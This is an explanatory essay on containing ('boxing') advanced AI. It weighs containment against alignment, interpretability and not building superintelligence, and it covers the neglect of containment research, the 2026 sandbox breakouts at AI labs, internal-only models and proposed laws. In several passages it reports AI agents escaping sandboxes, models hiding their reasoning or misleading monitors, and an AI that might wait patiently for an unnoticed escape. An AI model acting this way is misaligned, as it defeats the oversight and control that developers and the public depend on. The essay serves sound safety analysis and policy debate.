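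That result depends on the developers actually stopping, which OpenAI failed to do after its early warnings in 2026. It also assumes that the AI keeps trying at random, whereas a patient one would wait for a chance it expected nobody to notice. The arithmetic is still encouraging for a laboratory testing models that are clumsy about escaping, as some agents were in 2026.

### Buying time for experiments

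Byrnes describes containment during training as a race to make the AI's motivations safe before it can escape its sandbox. The box has to hold only until the AI no longer resists correction. Six extra months of containment could be decisive if developers need five, but would be much less useful if they need ten years.

Containment also gives researchers a place to run experiments that would be reckless anywhere else. To learn how a model behaves when it can steal credentials, for example, they have to give it what looks like an opportunity. A developer who trains a model with open internet access and confines it only afterwards loses much of this benefit. The model may already have done things online that a reset can't undo, and the developer will have had to supervise it in the setting where supervision is hardest.

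This is the best of the five claims, but it makes the value of containment depend on alignment research. A year of safe experiments is worth a lot if researchers can use them to fix the AI's goals, but if alignment turned out to be impossible, it would only postpone the decision about what to do with a dangerous machine. People who accept the argument have good reason to fund both better sandboxes and the researchers who will use them.

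### Are the rival approaches any better established?

No one has demonstrated a way to align superintelligence. Geoffrey Irving, cofounder and chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, expects that full superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. According to Tom Reed's summary of an interview recorded in June 2026, Irving thinks AI companies' alignment plans might work but lack compelling evidence for the transition beyond human-level AI. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) presents the far more pessimistic view of MIRI, whose researchers expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligence with something like the field's current understanding and methods.

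Other researchers have become more hopeful. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit an AI safety job because he saw "no point" in doing more speculative alignment work and thinks current strategies will be enough. David Dalrymple, who made the argument about information leaking into computers, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. The new estimate assumes no further progress on alignment. The article finds that some of the biggest problems are far from solved.

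Informed people disagree so widely about other approaches to AI safety that the evidence for those approaches can't be decisive. If someone rejects containment because it might fail, a defender of boxing can fairly reply that the alternatives might fail too. But that reply gives no reason to think containment will succeed. Strong containment is also unproven, and two unproven approaches can have very different chances of working, just as two untested treatments for the same disease can.

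### Why Byrnes sees no path from boxing to safety

Byrnes, who last revised his discussion in January 2026, accepts more of the engineering case for containment than most critics do. He thinks people could build a leakproof box if they really tried, and he would like somebody to build the sealed room that Cohen and colleagues designed.

He objects that people build an AI to use it, and once they start following its blueprints, it can affect the world outside the box through them. He considers several other ways of making an AI safe without aligning it, including keeping it ignorant of human beings and restricting it to actions with little impact. He finds them all either implausible or so restrictive that they amount to not building the AI.

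Alignment doesn't guarantee safety either. Byrnes uses "alignment" for what an AI is trying to do and "safety" for what happens, so an AI could do exactly what its designers intended and still cause a disaster. In an example he borrows from the researcher John Wentworth, people ask an AI to design a fusion power plant and forget to ask whether the design would make it easier to build nuclear weapons.

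But people with an aligned AI can ask it what they have overlooked. Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that they could muddle through to safety this way, because the AI would sincerely try to help them find their mistakes. People with a misaligned AI in a perfect box would have no reason to trust its answers, so they would have to solve the remaining problems largely by themselves. This is the strongest argument against considering containment as promising as alignment.

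Defenders of boxing can reply that some answers don't require trust. Operators can check a mathematical proof or a fix for a known software flaw themselves, so a boxed AI could still do a lot of valuable work. Researchers in the field of AI control study how to get useful work out of models that may be trying to subvert their safeguards.

The reply is weakest for the work that would matter most. If a boxed AI proposed a new way to align its successors, researchers could test the method on today's models, but it might fail only on more capable ones. So they would have to judge it partly by the AI's own arguments. Byrnes is also writing about "brain-like" AI that learns from scratch, and he expects that methods relying on language models' typical behavior will work poorly on it. Someone who expects advanced AI to resemble today's language models has less reason to share his pessimism.

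Byrnes sees value in some containment work. He is enthusiastic about open-source sandboxes that are hard to escape and pleasant enough to use that developers will choose them over less secure ones. He hopes that training a powerful new model on a machine with no network connection will come to seem like an obviously reasonable precaution.

### One leak from catastrophe

Some safety researchers think that confining a dangerous AI can make matters worse. The system can't escape if nobody builds it, but once a laboratory has built and boxed it, a single leak could be catastrophic, as with a stored lethal virus. On this view, cutting the AI off from the internet gives developers false comfort, because an AI clever enough to cause a disaster online could very likely cause one another way.

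A box could also encourage developers to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose an unboxed system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe and a boxed one has a 1% chance. If the developers feel safe enough to run twenty boxed systems instead of one unboxed system, the total risk rises from 10% to 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%, even though each system is ten times safer.

This objection is decisive against a company that would not build the system without a box, but it has little force against one that would build it anyway. It also assumes that developers know which systems are dangerous. Boxing every powerful new model by default, including those they believe are safe, gives them some protection when they are wrong.

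People disagree about how many developers intend to rely on a box. Critics have read the leading companies' plans to limit what their AI systems can reach as a sign that they are relying on boxing. Others reply that those companies expect their training methods to work and want to restrict the AI while training continues. A company could install the same sandbox in either case, so the difference would show only if it found evidence that the model's goals were bad and had to choose between stopping and trusting the barriers.

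### What if someone else builds an unboxed AI?

Even a perfect box protects people only from the AI inside it. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that some other group builds a dangerous system without one. Over five years the chance is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, however careful the first laboratory is. Byrnes considers this the big problem, because another group could build such a system while the careful developers are still working. He raises the same objection to an AI that knows mathematics but nothing about the real world. It might be quite safe and prove wonderful theorems, but it would not stop the other group.

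A single aligned AI doesn't automatically solve this problem either, because if it stays in one laboratory, a careless competitor can still build a misaligned one. The aligned AI is more likely to help only because people could let it do more, such as repairing the world's software or advising governments in an emergency. A boxed AI could do some of this work too, but more slowly and with people checking each step.

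The alternative is a rule that binds everybody. Kuperman thinks governments will have to regulate AI whichever safety method people prefer, and compares it to nuclear power, which governments regulate even though an accident would affect one region rather than all of humanity. Competition would make any such rule harder to maintain, but a rule about boxes would at least be easier to enforce than a rule about goals, because an inspector can look for a network cable or measure radio emissions, while no instrument measures whether a model's values are good.

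### Four approaches compared

Containment should also be compared with interpretability and with not building superintelligence. All four approaches depend on assumptions, but they differ in how they fail and in whether anyone would notice the failure.

| Approach | What it assumes | How it fails | Is the failure visible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment | Developers have closed every route the AI can use, and people handle its answers carefully | The AI finds a flaw, persuades someone or gives harmful advice | A break-in often leaves records; bad advice may not |
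| Alignment training | Rewarding good behaviour produces good goals, which persist in new situations | The model learns a different goal that earned the same rewards | Often in weak models; perhaps not in one that hides its goals |
| Interpretability | Researchers can find and correctly read the parts of a model that matter | They miss a dangerous goal or misread it | A false alarm can come to light; a missed danger looks like a clean result |
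| Not building it | Everyone able to build it agrees not to, or governments can stop them | Somebody cheats, or the agreement collapses | Large data centres are hard to hide; small or disguised projects are easier |

Containment failures are fairly easy to detect, at least when they are break-ins. Investigators could reconstruct much of what happened in 2026 from the records the agents left. But detecting a failure helps only if somebody looks in time and the damage is reversible.

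Alignment training gives developers more practice than containment does. Hundreds of millions of conversations will expose many small faults in a model, and correcting them is easy compared with recovering from an escape. But practice may not reveal the most important failure, which is a model that behaves well because it expects to gain by it. Interpretability could in principle expose such a model, while it is hard to see how a box could do so by itself. Researchers would still want to keep the model in a box while they examined it, since interpretability might miss the problem.

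Refusing to build superintelligence is the only one of the four approaches that never requires anyone to contain or correct a hostile machine, but it depends on changing what people and governments do. Bensinger and colleagues believe that a sufficiently aggressive policy response could avert catastrophe. If they are right about the odds of catastrophe, neither containment nor alignment is an adequate plan. Refusal would give up, or at least delay, whatever good a safe superintelligence could do if they have overestimated the danger.

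Given these differences, it is reasonable to claim that containment is as promising as other approaches for a model still being trained or tested. Containment works before anyone understands the model, its tools already exist, and the other methods need somewhere safe to operate. The claim is much harder to defend for a superintelligence that people want to use for years. Its operators would need a box that could hold a far more capable attacker, and they would still have to decide what to do with answers they couldn't check.

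### Does containment have to come first?

Mustafa Suleyman, a cofounder of DeepMind who now runs Microsoft AI, is probably the best-known advocate of putting containment before alignment. In *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), he describes containment as securing and controlling a system, and alignment as making it "care" enough about humans not to harm them. He expects a superintelligence to keep improving, so people would have to contain and align it "constantly, in perpetuity", and every company and government would have to take part. He writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring explanation of how to do this.

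A month later, he told Bloomberg (2025) that containment and alignment were "necessary prerequisites" for releasing a superintelligence. In a January 2026 LinkedIn post, quoted in Business Chief's *Inside CEO Mustafa Suleyman’s Vision for Microsoft AI*, he wrote that the two are not interchangeable and that containment has to come first. Without it, he added, alignment is "the equivalent of asking nicely".

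Suleyman uses "containment" more broadly than people who write about boxing do. In Marketplace's *It's imperative and nearly impossible to contain artificial intelligence, expert says* (2023), he defines it as always having the ability to slow a technology down or stop it. In *AI can be an extraordinary force for good*, he writes that containment doesn't look possible and yet must be, and he discusses national and international regulation as what seems to be the key to it. A treaty against building superintelligence would count as containment in this sense, even though there would be no superintelligence to box. His ranking therefore supports keeping the power to stop AI, but it only weakly supports the claim that sealed rooms and sandboxes deserve as much effort as alignment.

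Microsoft's own plans don't follow a simple order either. Axios' *Microsoft launches "Humanist Superintelligence" push* (2025) quotes Suleyman as saying that the company is pursuing, and should pursue, recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to improve themselves. He admitted that the balance was difficult to manage. Taken literally, "containment first" would mean having the barriers in place before starting a process that could make the AI much harder to contain.

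In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft code of conduct for its models. *Microsoft AI chief* (Herrera, 2026) describes the company's approach as centred on control of the models and the primacy of humans. *Microsoft floats rules for its AI models as industry weighs slowdown* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the code forbids models to resist shutdown or hide their reasoning. Both rules specify how a model should behave, and a model not disposed to follow them would comply only if a separate barrier forced it to. By Suleyman's own definitions, the rules are closer to alignment than to containment. In the same week, he warned that Anthropic's way of training Claude could make AI impossible to control, as *Microsoft AI chief says Anthropic is wrong about Claude* (Constantin, 2026) reports. Although his concern was control, he was criticising how a company shapes its model's goals.

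## Is containment neglected because it is unexciting?

Suleyman's ranking is unusual. The people who have worried longest about superintelligence have mostly put alignment first, and defenders of boxing complain that this group passed over containment because it was dull. We can check whether containment received little research by looking at papers, posts and projects, but to show that dullness was the reason, we would need to know why researchers chose other work.

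### How little research was there?

In 2016, Babcock and colleagues knew of no work on finding the most effective containment that developers could afford. They suggested basic projects, such as making ordinary sandboxes work with common machine-learning software and documenting the secure settings, testing that software for flaws an AI could exploit, and building debuggers that a hostile program couldn't mislead. They also wanted events in which a security researcher would take the AI's place and see what they could do. Their funding came from Effective Altruism Ventures and Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supports AI safety research, so at least some funders in the field thought containment worth studying.

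LessWrong's list of posts about boxing gives a rough idea of how much people discussed it. Of the 90 posts, 19 date from 2008 to 2015, one from 2016 or 2017, 18 from 2018 to 2021, 46 from 2022 to 2024, and six from 2025. The totals depend on which posts readers labelled, and the forum grew over these years, so a rise in posts doesn't necessarily mean that boxing received a larger share of attention. A few people can also change the totals, as in 2019, when Stuart Armstrong wrote six of the eight posts.

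One forum member recalled that the community mostly stopped talking about boxing after Yudkowsky's AI-box games, and that nobody pressed companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind to use it. Another replied that this was inaccurate. In their account, people broadly agreed that a box couldn't hold an increasingly capable AI for long, but had never agreed on whether to use one anyway to gain a few months or years.

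In 2023, a commenter blamed the safety community for companies connecting their AI models to the internet. According to the commenter, technology enthusiasts had suggested putting dangerous AI in a box, but dropped the idea after Yudkowsky explained why it would fail. Safety researchers were then surprised by the internet connections, but the commenter thought it strange to complain about them when nobody had said that boxing needed to happen. The commenter thought a strong campaign might have delayed Microsoft's new Bing chatbot and ChatGPT's plug-ins by a year or two, but admitted that we can't know.

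"Nobody" is an exaggeration. In 2022, *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* proposed that every organisation able to build an AGI should put its research environment in a tested box. All would accept the same level of risk, so none would have a reason to drop out. That year, *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* also called for a secure testing box that academics could use for free. But both were forum posts, and they didn't amount to a campaign.

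### Who says the work is too dull?

People assert the boredom explanation more often than they document it. Its clearest statement is a comment under *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)*. The commenter thought that simulated test worlds would probably be key to alignment, but that LessWrong rarely discussed them because they were a standard engineering approach and "not the kind of deep new theoretical insight" that interested most alignment researchers on the forum. This is one person's impression of one community. It concerns only one kind of box, and the commenter gave no example of a researcher who had turned the work down.

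*Why isn't AI containment the primary AI safety strategy* (Kuperman, 2025), the post that asks this question most directly, doesn't mention boredom. It answers the objections that a superintelligence would escape, that containment makes AI less useful, and that there is little point in building an AI only to confine it so heavily. But few people would admit to passing over a safety measure because it bored them, so the omission is only weak evidence that boredom isn't a cause.

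Comment counts on the LessWrong list offer some indirect evidence. A 2010 thought experiment about a boxed AI that makes threats has 391 comments, and a 2013 post asking what a boxed AI might say to avoid destruction has 355. Dougherty's working containment prototype and Jaworski's 2024 post on the cost of an encrypted box have none. This is what we would expect if people preferred puzzles to engineering. But Christiano's technical proposal for an encrypted box drew 162 comments, and older posts by well-known authors have had more time to attract readers. Boredom may have influenced which parts of containment people discussed, but we can't tell from the counts whether it kept anyone from working on the rest.

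### Five explanations compared

Boredom has at least four rivals, and they make different predictions:

| Explanation | What we should see if it is right |
|---|---|
| The work is unglamorous engineering | Researchers take up the puzzles and the theory but leave practical work undone, even when they think it would help |
| The AI-box games persuaded people that boxing was hopeless | Interest falls after the games, and critics talk mainly about persuasion |
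| Researchers wanted methods that would hold against any superintelligence | They dismiss partial barriers, and interest grows once weaker systems become dangerous |
| Alignment and security specialists worked apart | AI developers make mistakes that security specialists would have caught, and existing security tools fit AI badly |
| Researchers judged the idea on its merits and found it weak | Critics give specific reasons, and would use a cheap box without investing in a better one |

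The dates don't fit well with the explanation that the games discouraged work on boxing. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a post on the EA Forum, suggests that the games may have helped convince the early AI safety community that constraining a superintelligence was a dead end. But two of the best-known papers on boxing appeared in 2012, a decade after the first games, and the longest recent gap in LessWrong's list came even later, from September 2015 to December 2017.

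The games also gave people a reason to distrust gatekeepers, but not a reason to abandon boxes. Babcock and colleagues cited the games and concluded that developers shouldn't let an untrusted AI hold two-way conversations once it passes some level of intelligence, but they continued designing the box. The games may still have discouraged people who never wrote about containment.

There is better evidence that researchers expected any box to fail against a superintelligence. In *Option control*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith observes that discussions of alignment often assume people can't realistically deny a superintelligence every option for taking over. He thinks the strongest argument for this assumption is that only another superintelligent agent could stop one from gaining that kind of power. If that is right, containment can't come before alignment, because people would first need a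 superintelligence they trusted to guard the box.

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, similarly complain that much of the conversation assumes "a kind of inevitability and fatalism". One commenter on the EA Forum post *Closing the feedback loop on AI safety research* applied the same standard, calling the creation of an adequate sandbox for AGI "prima facie intractable" and arguing that a sufficiently capable system could escape a simulation just as it could escape a box.

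One participant in the 2023 discussion described being held to this standard. They had suggested training an AI on data with nothing about humans or computers, studying it in a sandbox, and selling harmless products such as game worlds to pay for the work. Worried safety researchers told them that this might gain a little time but wouldn't work for the most extreme levels of intelligence. A few months later, by this account, the same kind of plan had started to sound reasonable compared with what companies were doing.

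Another forum member used chess to argue against the all-or-nothing standard. Stockfish, a chess program, would beat this person a hundred times in a row even without its queen, but would usually lose if it also gave up its rooks. A handicap too small to decide the game alone can decide it when combined with others. The analogy helps the case for partial barriers only if people can impose a large enough handicap, and nobody knows how large that would be for a superintelligence.

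The separation between alignment and security is also easy to document. Babcock and colleagues asked why ordinary security research hadn't solved containment, since an AI is one more piece of untrusted code. They thought malware containment was the closest well-studied problem, but that its requirements were significantly different. An analyst studying a computer virus, for instance, doesn't usually need to trust its output or run it across thousands of GPUs. Programmers also typically wrote machine-learning libraries without much thought for security.

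Ten years later, the two fields still had little contact. Green began his September 2026 post on containment by warning readers that he was a cryptography professor, adding, "I try hard not to work on AI". He presented himself as a referee of other people's arguments.

The technology blogger Alderson thinks AI safety and security engineering have different standards of proof. AI safety methods usually make bad behaviour less likely, while security engineers don't consider a known flaw fixed if the fix works only 99.99% of the time. Alderson cites a claim by Boris Cherny of Anthropic that the company had "largely solved" the practical threat of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI reads. In the test results Cherny attached, even the best model failed 2% of the time when the attacker had 15 attempts. If the attempts were independent, an attacker would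 have an even chance of succeeding after about 500. By contrast, chip makers and encryption providers redesigned their products because of attacks on the AES encryption standard that needed hundreds of millions of measurements.

The incidents of 2026 bear out the prediction about avoidable mistakes. Alderson writes that every security specialist they know would have failed OpenAI's sandbox design in a review. After its own incidents, Anthropic announced that it was setting its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default, which suggests that it hadn't done so before. Its human reviewers had also sometimes dismissed automated warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. According to Alderson, METR's agreement with OpenAI for the outside investigation excluded the effectiveness of the company's safeguards, the extent of the security breach and the quality of the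 repairs.

Some researchers judged boxing on its merits rather than neglecting it out of boredom. A commenter on *How Do We Align an AGI Without Getting Socially Engineered?* pointed out that developers can check whether a box's design is secure in theory but can't be sure the actual box behaves as designed. The commenter thought this gap might matter for roughly human-level systems, where boxing had the best chance of helping. They concluded that researchers might as well use boxes but shouldn't spend much effort on them when more important progress was possible elsewhere.

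Such judgements may not have been thorough. One forum member complained that discussions of boxing, including the one in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, usually explain why naive versions will fail and then assume that the whole approach is not worth pursuing. As a test case, this person proposed a stricter version in which the AI could send only 40 characters at a time, using letters and spaces, to a group of gatekeepers who each held a separate key. The gatekeepers would ask the AI for insights about alignment, on the theory that these are easier to check than to discover. The forum member agreed that relying on this would be a terrible idea and that it probably wouldn't work, but had seen nothing to show that its chance of success was as low as 1%.

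Researchers can reject naive boxes for good reasons and still know little about better ones. They had almost no experiments to go on. The commenter who said "we might as well use boxing" also assumed that developers would at least take the easy precautions, but the companies' later admissions contradict that.

The best-supported explanations are therefore the demand for a box that could hold any superintelligence and the separation between the two fields. They also help explain why boredom can seem to be the reason for the neglect. Writing secure settings for a sandbox may look tedious to someone who wants a theory of machine goals, but it is normal work for a security engineer. If more security engineers had been working on the problem, it would have mattered much less that alignment researchers found the work dull.

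### Has the neglect ended?

Many more people are building sandboxes for AI agents than in 2016, but most are working on ordinary product security. *SideKernel* cites 22 sources on these sandboxes, the market for which developed rapidly over about a year. The dangers it lists include instructions planted by outsiders, stolen data, and malware that a user installs because the AI invented the name of a software package. In each case, the agent is careless or somebody has tricked it.

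*Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a typical product of this kind, a sandbox that restricts the files and network connections available to code that an agent runs on a developer's machine. It adds about 5 milliseconds to a program's startup and doesn't need administrator privileges. These are sensible priorities, since people often skip sandboxes that slow them down. But Sandlock relies on the Linux kernel, so it has the same weakness as other operating-system sandboxes. *Agentic AI Security* (2025), a survey of the field, likewise presents sandboxing as a way to limit the damage if an agent is compromised.

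Research on confining a hostile system assumes that the agent itself may be trying to defeat the barriers. *Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, assumes that the agent may be malicious from the start, may take complete control of its own operating system, and may be working with malicious software on the host computer. This threat model is much closer to the one in the boxing literature. The paper cites the recent breakouts as a reason for the work.

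The two kinds of work overlap. Airlock adapts OpenShell, Nvidia's system for managing ordinary agents. Commercial sandboxes can therefore supply parts for a stronger box, but counting them all as containment research would greatly exaggerate how much exists.

AI companies are also putting more effort into containing their own models. In October 2026, OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* described offline environments for training and testing. The company used its strongest models to attack these environments, and they found escapes from hardened virtual machines, new paths to the internet, and ways to communicate between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. Babcock and colleagues had proposed a similar exercise ten years earlier, with a human playing the AI.

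Governments have also worked on containment. After its own incident, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its riskiest hacking evaluations. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that several of the institute's teams then made the changes it had promised, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre. AISI had resumed most evaluations by October 1. The work brought together safety researchers and security specialists, groups that had previously worked apart.

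Network rules and monitoring were no more exciting in October than in July, but in between, developers had seen agents break out, with models well short of superintelligence. The timing fits the view that people had expected a box to matter only for superintelligence, and to fail there. It is also compatible with boredom as the reason for the neglect, since organisations will fund dull work after a bad enough scare.

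RAND has revived a different kind of containment, which would protect critical infrastructure from an AI that was already trying to do harm. Vermeer and Heitzenrater argue that even a superintelligence would have to obey the limits of computation, information theory and physics. *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try* welcomes the return to a "long lost paradigm", because protecting the targets could work against anyone's AI, including one that was never boxed. But the post criticises RAND for relying on measures such as air gaps, which human attackers have already crossed, and for proposing security reviews that could take years. RAND's plan shares some tools with boxing, but it does little for a laboratory that needs somewhere to test a model.

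Other parts of the problem still lag. Verma (2026), in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, argues that laboratories tightened containment quickly after the summer's breakouts, but that their ability to detect a loss of control hasn't kept pace with AI capabilities. Airlock is still a prototype and Guillotine a proposal. OpenAI and AISI built their new environments for their own work, and neither is the free testing box that *Timelines ARE relevant to alignment research (timelines 2 of ?)* called for. That box was meant for academics and small independent groups, who might stumble on a dangerous new design without a secure place to run it.

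## Would developers keep a powerful AI in a box?

Better sandboxes only help if developers use them. The AI researcher Beren Millidge had long been more hopeful about boxing than most people on LessWrong, but by February 2023 no longer believed that people would use it well, or even try to. Millidge was still hopeful about the engineering, because developers can combine many independent safeguards, and even a superintelligence would struggle to anticipate them all if it knew little about them.

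Millidge had hoped that people would keep a system they barely understood offline, and ideally leave AI research papers out of its training data. That view changed when Microsoft released a Bing chatbot that could search the web and seemed to run on GPT-4, OpenAI's strongest model at the time. Free software such as LangChain also let anyone connect other models to the internet. Millidge now expected developers to put an AGI online as soon as they had built it, and probably to let it make internet requests during training.

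For consumer products, this prediction has held up well. On December 2, 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month. Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through accounts the user connects. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said in October that more than 10 million people in the US and Canada had set up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half. Users grant this access one account at a time, so no single decision ends the AI's confinement.

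Millidge was too pessimistic about training and testing. Companies now hold back some of their strongest models, and OpenAI has built offline environments for training and testing. The sandboxes that failed at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026 were also meant to keep agents off the internet, but the companies strengthened them only after the break-ins.

### Why a careful company might still open the box

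The companies most able to build a strong box also have the most to lose by using one, because most restrictions on an AI remove something customers would pay for. An assistant that can't read email can't answer it, and one that needs a person to approve every step is slower than a rival product that doesn't. *FHE can't save us* argues that AI companies build powerful models mainly to deploy them, so a box that prevents deployment conflicts with the reason investors funded the model.

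A company also doesn't bear all of the harm it risks. Suppose that releasing a model without its box would earn a company an extra $5 billion but would carry a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, so the release is a bad bargain for society. But if the company is worth $100 billion, its owners can lose roughly that much at most, so their expected loss is only $1 billion. They come out $4 billion ahead on average, even if they accept this estimate of the danger.

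Competition makes the choice even harder. If a rival is going to release an equally risky model anyway, the careful company gives up its $5 billion and only about halves the total risk. It may also lose customers and the revenue that pays for its safety research.

Other industries have accepted large risks in exchange for speed. In 2012 a software fault cost the trading firm Knight Capital about $440 million, but financial firms kept using automated trading. Armed forces also have reasons to give machines more independence, because an enemy can jam a remotely piloted drone's radio link and a human pilot may react too slowly in air combat.

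People can also give up control without opening the box. If an AI's first hundred recommendations turn out well, a manager may approve the next one without checking it. Following the recommendation may be safer for the manager's career too, since it's easier to defend a mistake made by following a trusted system than one made by ignoring it. The AI would then be making the decisions even though it still had no network connection.

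Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, thinks competition can also spread good practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that after a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice they named. He calls this a "race to the top".

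This kind of pressure works best on practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can compare companies' published policies, but can't easily tell whether a research cluster blocks outgoing traffic. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) questions whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the risks worse, but notes that Amodei's company is winning the race.

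Boxing would fail as a safeguard if even one capable developer refused to use it. The more the leading companies restrict their products, the more a newcomer can gain by offering an unrestricted one.

### Models that anyone can run

Companies that publish a model's weights give up the ability to contain it. Anyone with suitable hardware can download the model, connect it to the internet and train it further, which can remove its safeguards. The developer can't monitor these copies or switch them off.

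Millidge estimated in 2023 that open models were at most a year or two behind the best ones. By late 2026 they were some months behind. If the gap is nine months, a laboratory that boxes the world's most capable model has about nine months before outsiders can run something similar without a box. The box can't extend that period, but the laboratory could use the time to find out what the model can do, warn the organisations it might attack and help them repair their systems.

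Open weights do have one advantage for containment, since they let outsiders box the whole model themselves. An agent that depends on a company's servers has to stay connected to them, as the one in the Airlock prototype did. A university or small research group could instead run an open model on a machine with no network connection, though each user decides whether to do so.

### Who would hold the key?

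*The pragmatic side of cryptographically boxing AI* (Jaworski, 2024) argues that strict boxing, if it did catch on, would concentrate power in the hands of whoever controlled the box. The rewritten version of the post suggests that this risk could be comparable to that from a misaligned AI, even if the people in charge had no bad intentions.

A box protects the public from the AI, but not from the people who operate it. If one company could privately consult a superintelligence about financial markets, weapons or how to win an election, it could gain enormous power over everyone else even if the AI never escaped. Better containment would make this worse in one respect, because it would also keep everyone else from using the AI.

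Splitting the decryption key among several institutions, as Jaworski suggests, would help, but if any four of seven keyholders can unlock the AI, four could conspire to misuse it. Raising the minimum to six would make a conspiracy much harder, but any two keyholders could then block every use of the AI, including an urgent one. Publishing all of the AI's answers would make secret misuse harder, but would also let the AI try to influence the whole public.

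A single AI project would involve the same trade-off. If a group of countries had only one project between them, its managers would face less pressure to cut corners on containment. However, *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?*, a research note from December 2024, concludes that centralising development would probably do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, though it stresses that this is very uncertain. People who want strong containment therefore also need a plan for overseeing whoever runs it.

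### Keeping the strongest models inside the company

AI companies are already discussing a weaker form of restriction. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believe the strongest internal models can be safely released, and that these models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the models have hidden their reasoning or given monitors a misleading version of it.

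One option under discussion is to stop releasing new frontier models and use them only inside the company. Some people want to stop training such models altogether, while some insiders think the problems can be fixed. Because the sources are anonymous, readers can't tell how common each view is. Several employees told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

Internal use is more attractive to a company than a real box, because a model can be valuable without being released. It can speed up the company's own research, and the company can sell or publish what it produces. For example, if a company used an unreleased model to prove a major mathematical conjecture, other mathematicians could check and use the proof without access to the model.

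But keeping a model internal only restricts who can use it. The model could still reach some of the company's most sensitive computers, and a box is meant to restrict that access. A model that helps with AI research needs to read the company's code, run experiments and use its computing clusters. Those systems may also hold the weights of other models, the records that monitors rely on and the credentials that protect both.

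The model's work would also leave the box, even if the model didn't. Suppose it writes part of the training code for its successor, and the company later releases that successor to hundreds of millions of people. A subtle flaw in the code, deliberate or not, would affect all of them. Engineers could check every line for such flaws, but companies use AI for research largely because it can produce more work than their staff could. Checking everything the model does also becomes harder as it gets better at research.

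Internal use also means fewer people can discover problems. Outside researchers and ordinary users often find faults that a model's developers missed, but they can't examine an unreleased model. Mills notes that unreleased models caused some of the industry's most serious incidents, including the attack on Hugging Face. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, adding that the company's responsibility starts in training and covers how it uses its own models.

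A company could keep a model internal and put it in a strong box, with no access to the company's training systems. It might use the model to prove theorems or find flaws in copies of old software, and have people check the results. This would be much safer, but the company would lose most of the gain in research speed that made internal use attractive.

### Amodei's speed limit

On November 30, 2026, Amodei proposed five principles for a law on frontier AI. They are risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators who work inside the companies, a limit on how fast AI can improve AI, and slower development at the frontier. He still thinks a general pause would be infeasible and undesirable.

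The speed limit is the proposal most directly relevant to internal use. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on making future models more capable. *Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI* (Parekh, 2026) points out that this wait is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

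This is similar to a quarantine, but it restricts what the model may work on rather than what it can reach. Two weeks may also be too short to discover a problem, since OpenAI took nearly eight weeks to begin halting its tests in 2026 and Anthropic needed even longer to find its first incidents. Sixty days would have been just long enough for OpenAI. AISI needed only three days, so a short wait could still help if people are watching closely.

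Anthropic also delayed pretraining, the first major stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect its models' weights and improve alignment, and that no security incident had forced the decision. Amodei writes that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so if Anthropic was three months ahead of its closest rival, a six-week delay gave up almost half its lead.

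This is some of the best evidence against Millidge's prediction, since a company made a real sacrifice for security before anything had gone wrong with that model. Investors didn't seem to mind. Parekh notes that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the day of the announcement, although we can't infer from one morning's share price how investors would react to a year's delay.

But Anthropic chose the length of the delay and could change its mind. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that a draft bill the company had circulated to lawmakers only six weeks earlier was much weaker than a rival bill in Congress, and might even have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. Amodei asked for more in his November proposals, but companies can't be expected to keep costly promises indefinitely if their competitors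 haven't made them.

### What the law requires

Neither California's nor New York's law on frontier AI requires developers to contain a model during testing or internal use. The measures that come closest are voluntary or haven't been passed.

| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Is there a duty to contain a model in testing or internal use? |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | No |
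| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | No |
| EU code of practice | Voluntary | Partly, for companies that sign it |
| White House accord | Voluntary | A general pledge with no legal force |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft in Congress | No specific duty reported, but tests before internal use |
| California's suit against OpenAI | Filed on November 16, 2026 | Not unless a court finds one in existing law |

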